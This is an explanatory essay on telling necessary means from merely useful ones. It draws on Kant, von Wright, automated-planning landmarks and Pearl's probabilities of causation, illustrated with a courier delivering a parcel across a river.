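# Necessary Means and Merely Useful Means: How to Tell Them Apart and What They Predict About Goal-Directed Agents

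## Ends, means and the kinds of means

An end is what an agent is trying to bring about, and a means is an action or condition that helps to bring it about. Suppose a courier must deliver a parcel to a clinic across a river. Holding the parcel is a necessary means, because she cannot deliver it otherwise. Charging her electric van before she leaves is merely useful, because she could easily arrive on the charge she already has, but roadworks may force a detour. The bridge and the ferry are alternative means, because either would get her across the river.

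These differences affect what it makes sense for an agent to do and what an observer can expect of it. This includes artificial agents whose designers specified a goal and left the steps open. The starting point is Aristotle's observation in *Nicomachean Ethics* that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, but assumes that end and considers how to reach it.

### Definitions

The *end*, or final goal, is what an agent is trying to bring about for its own sake in the context under discussion. An end in one context can be a means in another. The courier presumably delivers parcels to earn a living, so in a discussion of her life as a whole, the delivery would be a means. A *sub-goal* is something an agent pursues as a means to a further end. For the courier, getting across the river is a sub-goal.

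Whether a means is necessary depends on exactly what the end is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) notes that "end" sometimes refers to an action, such as lighting a room, and sometimes to a state of affairs, such as the room's being lit. If the courier's end is that the clinic has its parcel, she need never touch it, because a colleague could take it there. But if her end is to deliver it herself, as the example assumes, she has to hold it.

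A *necessary means* is part of every available way of reaching the end from the present situation. Similarly, Aristotle in *Metaphysics* counted as necessary the conditions without which some good cannot come about, such as drinking a medicine to get well or sailing to Aegina, a Greek island, to collect one's money. In *Physics*, he wrote that a saw has to be iron if there is to be any sawing, so the iron is necessary on a hypothesis and not unconditionally. The definition has to mention the present situation because a change in circumstances can change which means are necessary. The trip to Aegina stops being necessary if a friend offers to bring the money over, and the ferry becomes necessary for the courier when the bridge closes.

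A *sufficient means* guarantees the end if the agent takes it. Few everyday means are sufficient, except for the last step of a task. Handing the parcel over at the clinic's front desk is sufficient for delivering it, because the delivery consists of that handover.

A *useful means* makes the end more likely but is not necessary for it, like the extra charge in the van. A *productive means* is part of the process that brings the end about, whether or not the end would have come about without it. If the courier arrives by driving over the bridge, then driving over the bridge was a productive means, even though the ferry was also available.

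The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four ways a means can help to bring about an end. It can cause the end, as flicking a switch lights a room. It can be part of the end, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata. It can fulfil a precondition, as when someone registers for a conference in order to attend it. Or it can prevent an obstacle, as a vaccination prevents an illness that might have stopped a pupil from finishing the school year.

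The courier's trip includes all four kinds of means. Driving causes the parcel to be at the clinic, handing it over is part of delivering it, and signing in with the porter fulfils a precondition. If the porter locks the only gate at six and she cannot get there before seven, a phone call asking him to leave it open prevents an obstacle. None of these relations alone determines whether a means is necessary. Registration may be the only way into a conference, but most pupils would have finished the school year even without vaccination.

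### Where the categories cross

A useful means is by definition not a necessary one, but otherwise the labels combine fairly freely, so they do not form a ranking with sufficient means at the top and useful ones at the bottom.

| What the courier does | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Useful? | Productive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the parcel | Yes | No | No, because it is necessary | Yes |
| Charges the van first | No | No | Yes | Only if the journey uses the extra charge |
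| Takes the bridge | No, the ferry also crosses | No | Depends on what she would do otherwise | Yes, if she arrives that way |
| Hands the parcel over at the front desk | No, the pharmacy counter also accepts parcels | Yes | Depends on what she would do otherwise | Yes |
| Phones the porter about the gate | Yes | No | No, because it is necessary | No, on a strict reading |

Holding the parcel is necessary and gets her nowhere by itself. The bridge is productive without being necessary. Whether it is also useful depends on the comparison: it beats staying on the near bank, but it does not beat an equally reliable ferry. (Choosing the right comparison is most of the work in measuring usefulness.)

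The phone call is unlike the other entries, and explaining it requires some theory of causation. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, the philosopher Ned Hall argued that "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, in which the later event would not have happened without the earlier one. The other is production, in which the earlier event helps to generate the later one. Usually both hold together, but a backup can make production occur without dependence. Crossing the bridge produces the arrival, but the arrival does not depend on crossing the bridge because the ferry was also available.

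An event can also depend on an earlier one without being produced by it when the earlier event merely removes a threat. In an example Hall discusses, heavy April rain saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. Without the rain, there would have been no forest left to burn in June, yet on Hall's view the rain did not produce the fire. Similarly, the courier's delivery depends completely on her phone call, but the call only stops the porter from locking a gate.

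Hall was more confident of the distinction between production and dependence than of his own analysis of production. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, reviewed the main theories of causation and concluded that none provides a complete reductive analysis. Hard cases will therefore remain matters of judgment, but most cases are easy to decide without a theory.

A means can also be useful without being productive. Elson (2019) gives the example of Rhys, who hopes to win a bike in a raffle and has reason to buy more tickets because they raise his chance of winning. If the first ticket he bought wins, the later tickets were still useful, even though they played no part in producing the win.

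Conversely, a means can be productive but not useful, as in a medical case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A doctor is certain to give a patient Drug 1, which is enough to relieve the pain. If the doctor adds Drug 2, it neutralises Drug 1 and then combines with it to form a third drug, which relieves the pain. Drug 2 is then part of what relieves the pain, even though it is superfluous. A necessary means can never be superfluous in this way, because the end cannot be achieved without it.

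In *Ends to Means*, Bedke (2017) considers whether a means could make its end less likely. Ann, a golfer who wants a hole in one, slices the ball badly, but it drops into the hole. The slice seems to have caused the hole in one while making it less likely. Bedke is not persuaded that this is such a means. Slicing the ball in exactly that way arguably did make the hole in one likely, but Ann lacks such fine control, so she could not have chosen it as a means. She can control whether she slices the ball at all, but slicing in general has a much weaker claim to be the cause.

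Bedke prefers to define a means purely as an action that makes the end more probable than it would be if the agent did the worst it could. Since Drug 1 is certain either way, Drug 2 doesn't make the end more probable, so it is not a means on this definition. This definition is narrower than ordinary usage, but Bedke has a good argument that probability is what counts when an agent has to choose.

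Suppose a rogue state has launched a nuclear missile, and an interceptor already in flight has a 0.5 chance of stopping it. Firing a second interceptor would raise the chance of stopping the missile to 0.75. Sending an electromagnetic pulse instead would raise it to 0.7, because the pulse has a 0.4 chance of disabling the warhead early, and the first interceptor would still have an even chance in the remaining 0.6 of cases. The pulse therefore has a 0.4 chance of helping to stop the missile, while the second interceptor has only a 0.25 chance, since it can help only if the first one misses. Someone who wants the missile stopped should still fire the second interceptor, because that raises the overall chance of success more. Whether a means helped produce the end matters more afterwards, in explaining how the end came about.

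### Kant's principle

The best-known principle about ends and means concerns only necessary means. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant wrote that whoever wills the end also wills, so far as reason governs his conduct, "the means that are indispensably necessary to it that are in his control". He considered this analytic, meaning that it follows from the concepts involved. His example is bisecting a line. Geometry has to teach us that this is done by drawing two arcs from the line's endpoints. But if someone knows that the line can be bisected only by drawing those arcs, then fully willing the bisection includes willing the arcs.

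"Willing" is stronger here than wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who would like to own a BMW but does not intend to take the sort of job that would pay for one. This is coherent, but it would not be if the person had decided to buy the car and believed that only such a job could pay for it.

The principle applies only to indispensable means. If the courier wills the delivery, she must will holding the parcel and crossing the river somehow, but the principle does not require her to will using the bridge or charging the van. Jonathan Way makes the general point in *Instrumental Rationality* that most ends have many possible means, and that an agent has to take the necessary ones and therefore some sufficient ones, but that it is much less clear what rationality demands beyond that.

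Kant discussed merely useful means shortly after stating the principle. He held that experience teaches that diet, frugality, politeness and restraint promote welfare on average, and he classed the advice to practise them as counsel, not command. His reason was that nobody can say exactly what happiness consists in, so nobody can prove that any particular action is necessary for it. This does not help much with the courier, because charging the van is still only useful even though the courier knows exactly what counts as delivering the parcel.

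### Three questions about a means

It helps to separate three questions about a means to an agent's end: how the means relates to the end, what a rational agent should do about it, and what a given agent will do. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024) describes a related contrast between reasoning that explains and predicts events and reasoning about what one ought to do.

Whether an action is a means to someone's end, whether she should take it and whether she will take it can have different answers even in a trivial case. Suppose someone wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Mixing the petrol with tonic is not a means to her end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that whether she should do it depends on the sense of "should", because the facts give her no reason to, but her intentions and beliefs fit together perfectly if she does. She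 will probably mix the drink unless she smells the petrol first.

Whether a means is necessary for an end or merely useful is a matter of fact. An observer doesn't need to know what the agent thinks to test whether the end can be reached without the means, or to estimate how much the means changes the chance of reaching it.

What a rational agent should do also depends on the drawbacks, or *disutility*, of each means. The standard tool for weighing these is *expected utility*, the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a delivery is worth 100 to the courier and a failure nothing, and charging has a disutility of 5 but raises her chance of arriving from 0.8 to 0.95. Charging first then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 100 − 5 = 90, against 0.8 × 100 = 80 for leaving at once. If the disutility were above 15, she would do better to leave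 at once, although charging would be just as useful. Without holding the parcel, however, her chance of delivering it is zero, so if holding it has too high a disutility, her only alternative is to give up the delivery.

A *goal-directed agent* is anything that chooses its actions by what it expects them to do for some end, and that chooses differently when the route to that end changes. A courier who takes the ferry when the bridge closes meets this definition, but a conveyor belt carrying the same parcel does not, because it would keep running as before. A navigation program that recalculates its route also qualifies, since the definition does not require consciousness.

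Wallace and Kiesewetter contrast human intentions with beliefs. A person who finds that a belief does not match the world comes under pressure to revise it. But a person who intends to go shopping on Wednesday, and notices that she has not yet gone, keeps the intention and goes when Wednesday comes. A goal-directed agent needs some state that works roughly as a human intention does, whatever that state consists of.

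Such an agent can still fail to take a means that it needs. In an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Broome imagines himself in a burning hotel. He intends to live and knows that the only escape is through an open window, but he sits on the windowsill and sings until the flames arrive. Going through the window is necessary, and it is plainly irrational not to do it, but an observer who relied only on those two facts would wrongly predict that he escapes. To predict what an agent will do, an observer also has to know what the agent believes about its options and how reliably it acts on its beliefs. If the means is merely useful, the observer also needs to know what the agent would have to give up to take it.

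## Testing whether a means is necessary

A means is necessary if the agent cannot reach the end without it, so the natural test is to remove the means and look for another route to the end. The test has four steps.

1. Fix the starting situation, including where the agent is and what it already has.
2. Fix the end, precisely enough to tell which outcomes would count as reaching it.
3. List the actions the agent can take, and check that some sequence of them reaches the end.
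4. Strike out the means, together with every action that would bring it about, and look again. If no remaining sequence reaches the end, the means is necessary.

If we remove the bridge, the courier can still take the ferry, so the bridge is not necessary. Picking up the parcel is necessary because she can't deliver it otherwise. One alternative that works is enough to show that a means is not necessary, but to show that it is necessary, we have to rule out every alternative.

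The check in step 3 is easy to skip. If a flood had stopped every crossing, the courier could not deliver the parcel with or without her hat. A tester who skipped the check would see only that she fails without the hat, and would conclude that she needs it.

### The hut and the word "ought"

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright proposed in *Deontic Logic and the Theory of Conditions* that "ought" statements are about this kind of necessity. On his account, saying that someone ought to do something means that doing it is a necessary condition of something else, which the speaker often leaves out. We can therefore always ask "What for?" If one person says that the courier ought to take the bridge and another says that she ought to stay at the depot, both can be right if they have different ends in mind, but at least one is wrong if they have the same end.

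In his definition, p is a necessary condition of q if q cannot be true without p. He also required q to be possible, which serves the same purpose as the check in step 3. Finally, he required that p could have been false, which excludes truisms. For example, the courier cannot deliver the parcel unless seven is a prime number, but it would be odd to say that seven ought to be prime.

*Practical Inference* (Zwart, Franssen and Kroes, 2018) models reasoning from ends to means on von Wright's best-known example. Someone wants to make a hut habitable. Unless she heats it, it will not become habitable. Therefore she must heat it. Von Wright called the premise about heating an *anankastic* statement, meaning one that says something is (or is not) a necessary condition of something else. The matching *technical norm* is "If you want to make the hut habitable, you must heat it." More generally, a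 technical norm has the form "If you want A and are in situation B, you ought to do X."

The inference is not obviously valid, because it draws a conclusion about what someone must do from a fact about what she wants and a fact about huts. Von Wright held that it was valid as a form of reasoning that does not reduce to the traditional ones. Zwart and colleagues found this ad hoc. They replaced "wants to" with "has obliged herself to", so that both the premises and the conclusion contain an obligation. If she is obliged to make the hut habitable, and every way of doing so involves heating it, then she is obliged to heat it. They concede that many wants are not obligations of this sort. They model something closer to Kant's willing than to an idle wish.

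The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed that a technical norm is true if and only if X is necessary for A in situation B. Zwart and colleagues accept that the norm is true if X is necessary, but they deny that X must be necessary if the norm is true. In standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the norm about the hut would be true of anyone who didn't want a habitable hut. If the norm's truth implied necessity, heating would then be necessary for habitability just because that person didn't want a habitable hut, which is absurd.

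Niiniluoto's version also included the condition "if you *believe* you are in situation B", but they dropped the reference to belief. They mention a complication involving Oedipus, who doesn't know that Jocasta, the widowed queen, is his mother. If he has to marry the queen to become king of Thebes, it is unclear whether we should say that he should marry Jocasta or that he should marry his mother. Once we leave beliefs out, whether marrying her is necessary doesn't depend on what Oedipus thinks he is doing. The starting situation in step 1 is likewise the agent's actual situation, even if the agent is mistaken about it.

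### The definition in terms of paths

Zwart and colleagues state the definition of a necessary means in *dynamic logic*, a logic for reasoning about how actions change what is true. They take it from an earlier paper by Hughes, Kroes and Zwart. An action β is a necessary means to φ in state S if and only if:

- for some action α, S ⊨ ⟨α⟩φ and α ⊳ β; and
- for every choice-free action α, if S ⊨ ⟨α⟩φ, then α ⊳ β.

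Here S is the starting situation and φ is a sentence describing the end, such as "the hut is habitable". α and β are actions, and an action can be a long series of smaller ones. S ⊨ ⟨α⟩φ means that, starting from S, some way of doing α makes φ true. α ⊳ β means that α *involves* β: nobody can do α without doing β along the way. (Whether one action involves another can also depend on S.) In ordinary words, at least one path reaches the end, and every path that does so includes β.

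The steps of β don't have to be consecutive, but they do have to be in order. To become a writer, someone has to write a book, but she can do other things between sittings. If β consists of packing a parcel and then sealing it, a series in which the agent seals the parcel before packing it does not involve β.

An action is *choice-free* if it leaves no alternatives open. "Cross by the bridge or the ferry" is not choice-free, so we split it into "cross by the bridge" and "cross by the ferry" and examine each separately.

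The definition does not account for probability. Suppose the ferry has stopped running, and a leaky rowing boat on the near bank would get the courier across one time in fifty. The bridge is then not strictly necessary, because she could still make the delivery by boat. But losing the bridge would cut her chance of success from near certainty to 2 per cent. Strict necessity is therefore a poor guide to how much losing a means would lower the chance of success.

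It is also rare. Zwart and colleagues admit that, with this definition, technical norms are "almost always false" in engineering and design, because hardly any design problem has a condition that is part of every solution. Even the hut may not need heating if its owner can insulate it well or wait for summer. They suggest that what engineers really mean is that *normally* the hut will not become habitable without heating. To model this, they would apply the definition to all the normal situations that resemble S. But they also concede that the required notion of similarity is barely recognisable in how people actually reason about means. (Niiniluoto allowed weaker norms too, including some for means that only make the end probable.)

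I think this admission weakens claims that a particular technique is necessary more than claims that a condition is. Lighting the stove is not necessary if an electric heater would do, but both work by warming the hut, and in winter a warm hut may well be necessary. It often helps to ask first which conditions must be met to reach the end, and then which actions could bring them about.

### Landmarks

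Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that develops programs to find sequences of actions leading to a goal. In *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2004) define a *landmark* as a fact that is true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal.

In this framework, a situation is a set of facts, such as "the courier is at the depot". Each action is defined by the facts that must be true before the agent can take it, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. A planning task consists of the available actions, the facts true at the start and the facts that make up the goal. A plan is any sequence of actions that leads from the start to a situation containing all the goal facts.

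A landmark is close to a necessary means, with two differences. First, the definition does not require that a plan exists, so in an unsolvable task every fact is a landmark, including the courier wearing a hat. Hoffmann and colleagues note this and say that the definition only makes sense for solvable tasks. Second, facts that are true at the start are automatically landmarks, even though the agent doesn't have to do anything to achieve them, and so are the goal facts.

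For every other fact, an appendix states the removal test almost word for word: the fact is a landmark if and only if the task becomes unsolvable when we ignore all the actions that would make it true.

### The courier's graph

We can draw the courier's task as a small graph if we leave out the porter and his gate. The courier starts at the depot, with the parcel on the shelf.

```
                           +--> bridge --+             +--> front desk --+
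depot --> holding parcel --+             +--> clinic --+                 +--> delivered
                           +--> ferry ---+             +--> pharmacy ----+
```

Four routes lead from the depot to a delivery, because she can use either crossing and then hand over the parcel at either place. The table counts the routes that remain after we remove part of the graph.

| Struck out | Routes left if the ferry runs | Routes left if it does not |
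|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 |
| Holding the parcel | 0 | 0 |
| The bridge | 2 | 0 |
| The front desk | 2 | 1 |
| The bridge and the ferry | 0 | 0 |

Holding the parcel is a landmark in both cases. The bridge is a landmark only when the ferry stops. The front desk is never a landmark, because she can always go to the pharmacy counter.

When the ferry is running, neither the bridge nor the ferry is a landmark, but every route uses one of them. "Bridge or ferry" is therefore a *disjunctive landmark*, a set of facts of which at least one must be true at some point in every plan. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010) gives a similar example, in which a box has to go by truck to an airport and then by plane to another city. "Box at the airport" is a landmark. Because either of two planes can carry the box, neither "box in plane 1" nor "box in plane 2" is a landmark, but "box in plane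 1 or plane 2" is a disjunctive landmark.

The logician von Wright had noticed the same structure. He observed that if "p or q" is necessary for some result and p is absent, then q "becomes" necessary. He treated this as a condition on a condition. In the courier's case, the bridge is necessary if the ferry isn't running. He also noted that when people say "p or q is necessary", they imply that neither is necessary by itself. Richter and Westphal's planner similarly discards a disjunctive landmark if it finds that one of the members is a landmark by itself.

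### Why exact answers are expensive

Anyone can check the courier's graph by eye, but Hoffmann and colleagues proved that, in general, deciding whether a fact is a landmark is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using an amount of memory that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest in this class, since a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

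The proof takes any planning task and adds a second way to reach its goal, which bypasses the original task completely but makes some new fact true along the way. The new fact is then a landmark if and only if the original task has no solution. Suppose the courier could reach the clinic either by shifting crates to clear a path through a crowded warehouse or by hiring a helicopter. The helicopter is necessary only if no sequence of shifts clears a path, so to find out whether she needs it, we have to find out whether such a sequence exists. We could therefore use a general method for recognising landmarks to determine whether any given planning task is solvable, a problem that other researchers had already shown to be PSPACE-complete.

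The removal test provides the other half of the proof. It determines whether a fact is a landmark by checking whether a reduced task is solvable, so finding landmarks is no harder than deciding solvability.

Testing whether a means is necessary can be hard because there are so many possible situations. If each of *n* facts can be true or false, there can be up to 2ⁿ situations. With 100 facts, that is more than 10³⁰, far too many for any computer to check one at a time. Many real tasks are much easier than this worst case, but no known method is guaranteed to settle every question about necessity in a reasonable time.

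### Finding some landmarks cheaply

Planners get around this by finding only some of the landmarks. The usual method works backwards from the goal. Both ways of handing over the parcel require the courier to be holding it and to be at the clinic, so those two facts must be landmarks. The two ways of arriving at the clinic have no requirement in common, because one starts from the bridge and the other from the ferry. But the planner can take one requirement from each to form the disjunctive landmark "bridge or ferry".

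The number of possible disjunctions grows very quickly, so Richter and Westphal keep only those with at most four members, all of the same type. They also apply a version of the removal test to a small graph that tracks one feature of the situation, such as the box's location. They delete one location at a time and check whether the start is still connected to the destination.

A backward search that considers every way of achieving a fact never produces a false landmark, but it misses useful information and found very few landmarks in several kinds of test problem. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore look only at the earliest ways of achieving each fact, which gives them more candidates, some of them false. They then check each candidate on a simplified task in which actions never make anything false. In the courier's simplified task, she would still be at the depot after reaching the clinic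 and still be holding the parcel after handing it over. A computer can quickly determine whether such a task is solvable.

They remove every action that would make the candidate true. If the goal is then out of reach even in the simplified task, it is also out of reach in the real one, so the candidate is a landmark. If the goal is still within reach, the test is inconclusive, because the simplification may have removed the obstacle that made the candidate necessary. Suppose the van's battery held enough charge for only one crossing, and the courier had to drive home afterwards. She would have to recharge. But driving never uses up charge in the simplified task, so she could get home without recharging, and the test would miss the landmark.

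Even an incomplete list of landmarks can help a great deal. Hoffmann and colleagues tested two versions of a planner called FF on 20 randomly generated delivery tasks with 48 packages each. Neither version solved any of them within the time limit, but both solved all 20 when landmarks served as intermediate goals. Another planner, LPG, improved only from 55 to 60 per cent. Using landmarks also generally made the plans for these delivery tasks longer.

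Their tests with simulated planetary rovers are more relevant to what an observer can predict. With several rovers, each able to reach most of the sites, there were usually several ways to do a job and few landmarks remained, so the researchers ran this experiment with a single rover. Zwart and his co-authors described the same pattern in engineering. An agent with more options has fewer necessary means, so strict necessity is less useful for predicting what a very capable agent will do on the way to its end.

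### How the test goes wrong

The most common mistake is probably overlooking an option. If the tester doesn't know about a footbridge behind the mill, the bridge will look necessary whenever the ferry stops running. Leaving out a real option can only make a means look more necessary than it is. Counting an unavailable option makes it look less necessary, as when someone calls the bridge dispensable because of a ferry that stopped running last year.

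A judgment that a means is necessary is therefore only as reliable as the tester's list of possible actions, and an agent that knows more than the tester may have routes that aren't on the list. Invention makes this worse. Zwart and colleagues acknowledge that their framework fixes in advance what is technically possible, which they say suits a backward-looking view of technology better than work at the frontier, such as the first transatlantic cable.

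The tester can also describe the end too narrowly. If we say that the courier's end is to drive the parcel over the bridge to the clinic, the bridge is necessary by definition, and we learn nothing about the river. Von Wright distinguished this kind of necessity from the kind that depends on circumstances. A good fountain pen ought not to leak, because a leaking pen does not count as a good one, while someone who wants to arrive on time ought to hurry because of how far away the place is. The two are easy to confuse when we infer an agent's end from its behaviour. An observer who sees the courier take the bridge every morning may include the bridge in her end, when she only takes it because it is quicker. To check, the observer can ask whether she would consider the job done if the parcel arrived some other way.

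The tester can also describe the means so broadly that it could hardly fail to be necessary. "Doing something that gets the parcel delivered" passes the removal test for any courier and any river. "Crossing the river somehow" is also broad, but it rules out the courier staying on the near bank. A more serious error is to show that a broad means is necessary and then treat a specific version of it as necessary too. If the van is the courier's only transport, she needs some charge in the battery, but she may not need to charge it before she leaves, because it may already hold enough. Similarly, the fact that she needs a crossing does not show that she needs two.

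Finally, what is necessary for a plan may not be necessary for the end. Once the courier has decided to take the ferry, she has to buy a ticket. But if the ticket office is closed, she can drive over the bridge instead.

Planning programs can make the same mistake. In an example from Hoffmann and colleagues, a traveller wants to get from city A to city D. The shortest route goes through E, and a longer one goes through B and C. The backward search considers only the earliest way to arrive at D, so it lists being at E as a candidate landmark. The program then tests the candidate by removing every road into E. The traveller can still reach D through B and C, so the program rejects the candidate. An observer might well see the traveller pass through E on every trip, but that would only show that she prefers the shorter route.

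## Measuring how much a useful means helps

The removal test shows whether an agent can do without a means, but it does not show how much the means helps. A simple measure of that is the difference the means makes to the chance of reaching the end:

P(end | do M) − P(end | do not M)

The first term is the probability that the agent reaches the end if it takes the means M, and the second is the probability if it does not. Suppose roadworks have made the courier's journey less reliable. Her probability of completing the delivery is 0.6 if she leaves at once and 0.9 if she charges the van first. Charging therefore raises her chance of success by 0.3.

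Necessary and sufficient means are the extreme cases of this measure. If a means is necessary, the second term is zero, and if it is sufficient, the first term is one.

### Why the formula says "do"

Taking a means is different from observing that someone has taken it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, explains the difference with a garden sprinkler. Someone who finds the sprinkler on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but she can infer neither if she turned it on herself. In Pearl's models, each equation describes one mechanism, such as the way the season affects the sprinkler. To represent turning the sprinkler on, we delete the equation that normally determines whether it is on, set the sprinkler to "on", and leave the other equations alone.

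The same difference can make a useful means look harmful. Suppose the road is clear on half of all mornings and obstructed on the other half. On clear mornings, the courier succeeds with probability 0.9 if she doesn't charge and 1 if she does. On obstructed mornings, the figures are 0.3 and 0.8. The averages over all mornings are the 0.6 and 0.9 we started with. But if she listens to the traffic report and charges only when the road is obstructed, she will succeed on 80 per cent of the mornings when she charges and 90 per cent of the others. Anyone who compared those two figures would conclude that charging lowers her chance of success by 0.1, when it actually raises it by 0.3 on average.

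This problem is called *confounding*. A third factor, here the state of the road, affects both whether she takes the means and whether she reaches the end. If she tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to charge, the road would no longer influence her choice, and over enough mornings the comparison would give an accurate estimate of how much charging helps.

### Necessary means that barely help

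Buying a lottery ticket is necessary for winning the lottery, but it raises the chance of winning only from zero to about one in a million. Charging the van is not necessary, but it raises the chance of success by about 30 percentage points, an increase about 300,000 times as large.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a less extreme case from Jackson and Pargetter. Professor Procrastinate has to accept a commission before he can review a book, but he is very unlikely to write the review even if he accepts. Professor Dispatch also has to accept first, but he would very probably write the review. Accepting is necessary for both, but it improves the prospects of a review far more in Dispatch's case. The difference a necessary means makes is the chance of success once the agent has taken it, since the chance is zero otherwise. We can't infer how large that chance is from the means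 being necessary.

### The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Pearl defined two quantities that capture this contrast. The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the probability that an agent who took the means and reached the end would have failed without the means. The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the probability that an agent who neither took the means nor reached the end would have succeeded with the means.

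On Pearl's reading, PS concerns whether the means sets off a process capable of producing the end, while PN concerns whether any other process would have produced it anyway. In his example, a gunman shoots at someone from 1,000 metres away. Shots from that distance rarely hit, so PS is low. But if this one did hit, the victim would presumably have lived had the gunman not fired, so PN is high. The lottery ticket has the same pattern, with a PN of 1 and a PS of about one in a million.

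Both quantities concern what would have happened on an occasion when something else did happen, so nobody can observe them directly. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, proved that two assumptions are enough to calculate them from ordinary frequencies. One is that there is no confounding. The other, which they call *monotonicity*, is that the means never prevents the end. Then:

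PN = [P(end | M) − P(end | not M)] / P(end | M)

PS = [P(end | M) − P(end | not M)] / [1 − P(end | not M)]

For charging the van, PN is 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3, and PS is 0.3 / 0.4 = 3/4.

We can see why by sorting 100 imagined mornings by what would happen with and without charging. On 60 she would arrive either way, on 30 she would arrive only if she charged, and on 10 she would fail either way. If she charged every morning, she would arrive on 90, and on 30 of those, or one in three, she would have failed without the charge. If she never charged, she would fail on 40, and on 30 of those, or three in four, she would have arrived if she had charged. The original difference of 0.3 comes from the same 30 mornings out of 100.

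PN is more relevant to explaining a past success or assigning responsibility for a harm. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible only if exposure to a hazard more than doubled the risk of the harm. When there is no confounding, such an increase guarantees that PN is above one half, so the harm probably would not have occurred without the exposure.

PS is closer to what someone wants to know after a failure, when she is considering whether to use the means next time. But it carries over only if the relevant background stays the same. Tian and Pearl think this assumption is more reasonable for a patient's genes than for an economy. In the courier's case, the assumption depends on whether the roadworks are still there.

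### When the assumptions fail

Suppose first that charging sometimes hurts. On a few mornings she would have arrived in time on the charge she already had, but stopping at the charger delays her until the porter has locked the gate. We can't tell from her success rates how many mornings are like that, but there can't be more than 10 in every 100, because she fails on only 10 when she charges. Since the net gain is 30 mornings, charging must save 30 if it never hurts and 40 if it hurts on 10. PN therefore lies between 30/90 and 40/90, and PS between 30/40 and 40/40. These are the limits that Tian and Pearl's theorem gives for the case without confounding, and they proved that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions.

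Confounding does more damage. If neither assumption holds, then an experiment alone, or records of what people chose to do alone, leave PN anywhere between 0 and 1. Combining the two can help a great deal. If charging never hurts, the correct formula is:

PN = [P(end) − P(end | do not M)] / P(M and end)

When the courier charges only on obstructed mornings, PN is (0.85 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 0.625. This is higher than 1/3 because she now charges only when she is most likely to need the charge.

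Tian and Pearl show how large the correction can be with invented figures for a lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment, 16 in every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it, so the simple formula gives a PN of only 0.125. But when patients choose for themselves, the terminally ill all avoid the drug, and 2 in 1,000 users die, against 28 in 1,000 non-users. If half the patients choose the drug, the non-users' deaths come to 14 per 1,000 of the whole population, which accounts for everyone who would die without the drug. So every user who died would have lived without it, and PN is 1.

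So far, we have assumed that each morning there is a fact about whether she would have arrived without charging, even if nobody knows it. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study cases where the outcome is still a matter of chance after we have taken every cause into account. If the model leaves out no causes, then imagining that she had not charged means drawing the outcome again, using the probabilities for mornings when she doesn't charge. PN is then the chance of failing without the means, 0.4, and PS is the chance of succeeding with it, 0.9.

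Watson and Beckers also point out that monotonicity is very demanding in such a world, because it requires that, given the full background, either the means guarantees the end or the end is impossible without it. They propose the weaker assumption that the means never lowers the *chance* of the end, whatever the background. The table shows what each set of assumptions implies for charging the van, including the result of putting the van's success rates into their formulas.

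| Assumption, with no confounding | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|
| Charging never prevents a delivery | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Charging may sometimes prevent one | 0.33 to 0.44 | 0.75 to 1 |
| Charging never lowers the chance of one | 0.33 to 0.43 | 0.75 to 0.96 |
| Pure chance, with no hidden causes | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The difference is 0.3 in every row, so someone deciding whether to charge can use it without knowing how chance works or how often charging backfires.

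### Compared with what?

"Do not M" is still ambiguous, because it doesn't specify what the agent does instead. If the bridge and the ferry are equally reliable, neither adds anything to the courier's chance of success when she would otherwise use the other. Yet losing both would make the delivery impossible, so we cannot find the value of a set of means by adding up the difference each one makes.

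Philosophers have debated this problem by asking what it is for an action to *promote* an end. *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire* (Behrends and DiPaolo 2011) examines two proposals. Stephen Finlay holds that an action promotes an end if it makes the end more likely than it would have been if the agent had not performed that action. Mark Schroeder instead compares the end's likelihood given the action with its likelihood if the agent had done nothing.

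Finlay's baseline fits the ordinary question of whether an action made any difference. Behrends and DiPaolo object with the case of Debbie, who can satisfy a desire by pressing button A or button B, but not button C. She presses A, but if she hadn't, she would have pressed B. Her desire would have been satisfied anyway, so on Finlay's account pressing A did not promote it. Behrends and DiPaolo find this hard to believe, because pressing A guaranteed what she wanted, and she plainly had more reason to press A than C.

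Schroeder's baseline has the advantage that it does not depend on which other action the agent was inclined to take. But it can never count doing nothing as promoting an end, because doing nothing cannot make the end more likely than doing nothing does. This is awkward when an end will come about only if the agent keeps still.

Eden Lin proposed comparing the chance of the end with what it was before the action. This is perhaps the most natural reading of "making something more likely", and it doesn't require imagining what the agent would have done instead. Lin replies to the case of Debbie that pressing A did raise the probability if there was some chance that she would press C. If there was no such chance, her desire was already certain to be satisfied, and Lin accepts that she did not promote it.

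Elson objects in *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability* that the probability beforehand that a desire will be satisfied already reflects the agent's own inclinations. Suppose Debbie has only buttons A and C, and she is certain to press A because it will satisfy her desire. The probability that her desire will be satisfied is then 1 both before and after she presses A, so on Lin's account she has promoted nothing, even though whether her desire is satisfied depends on which button she presses.

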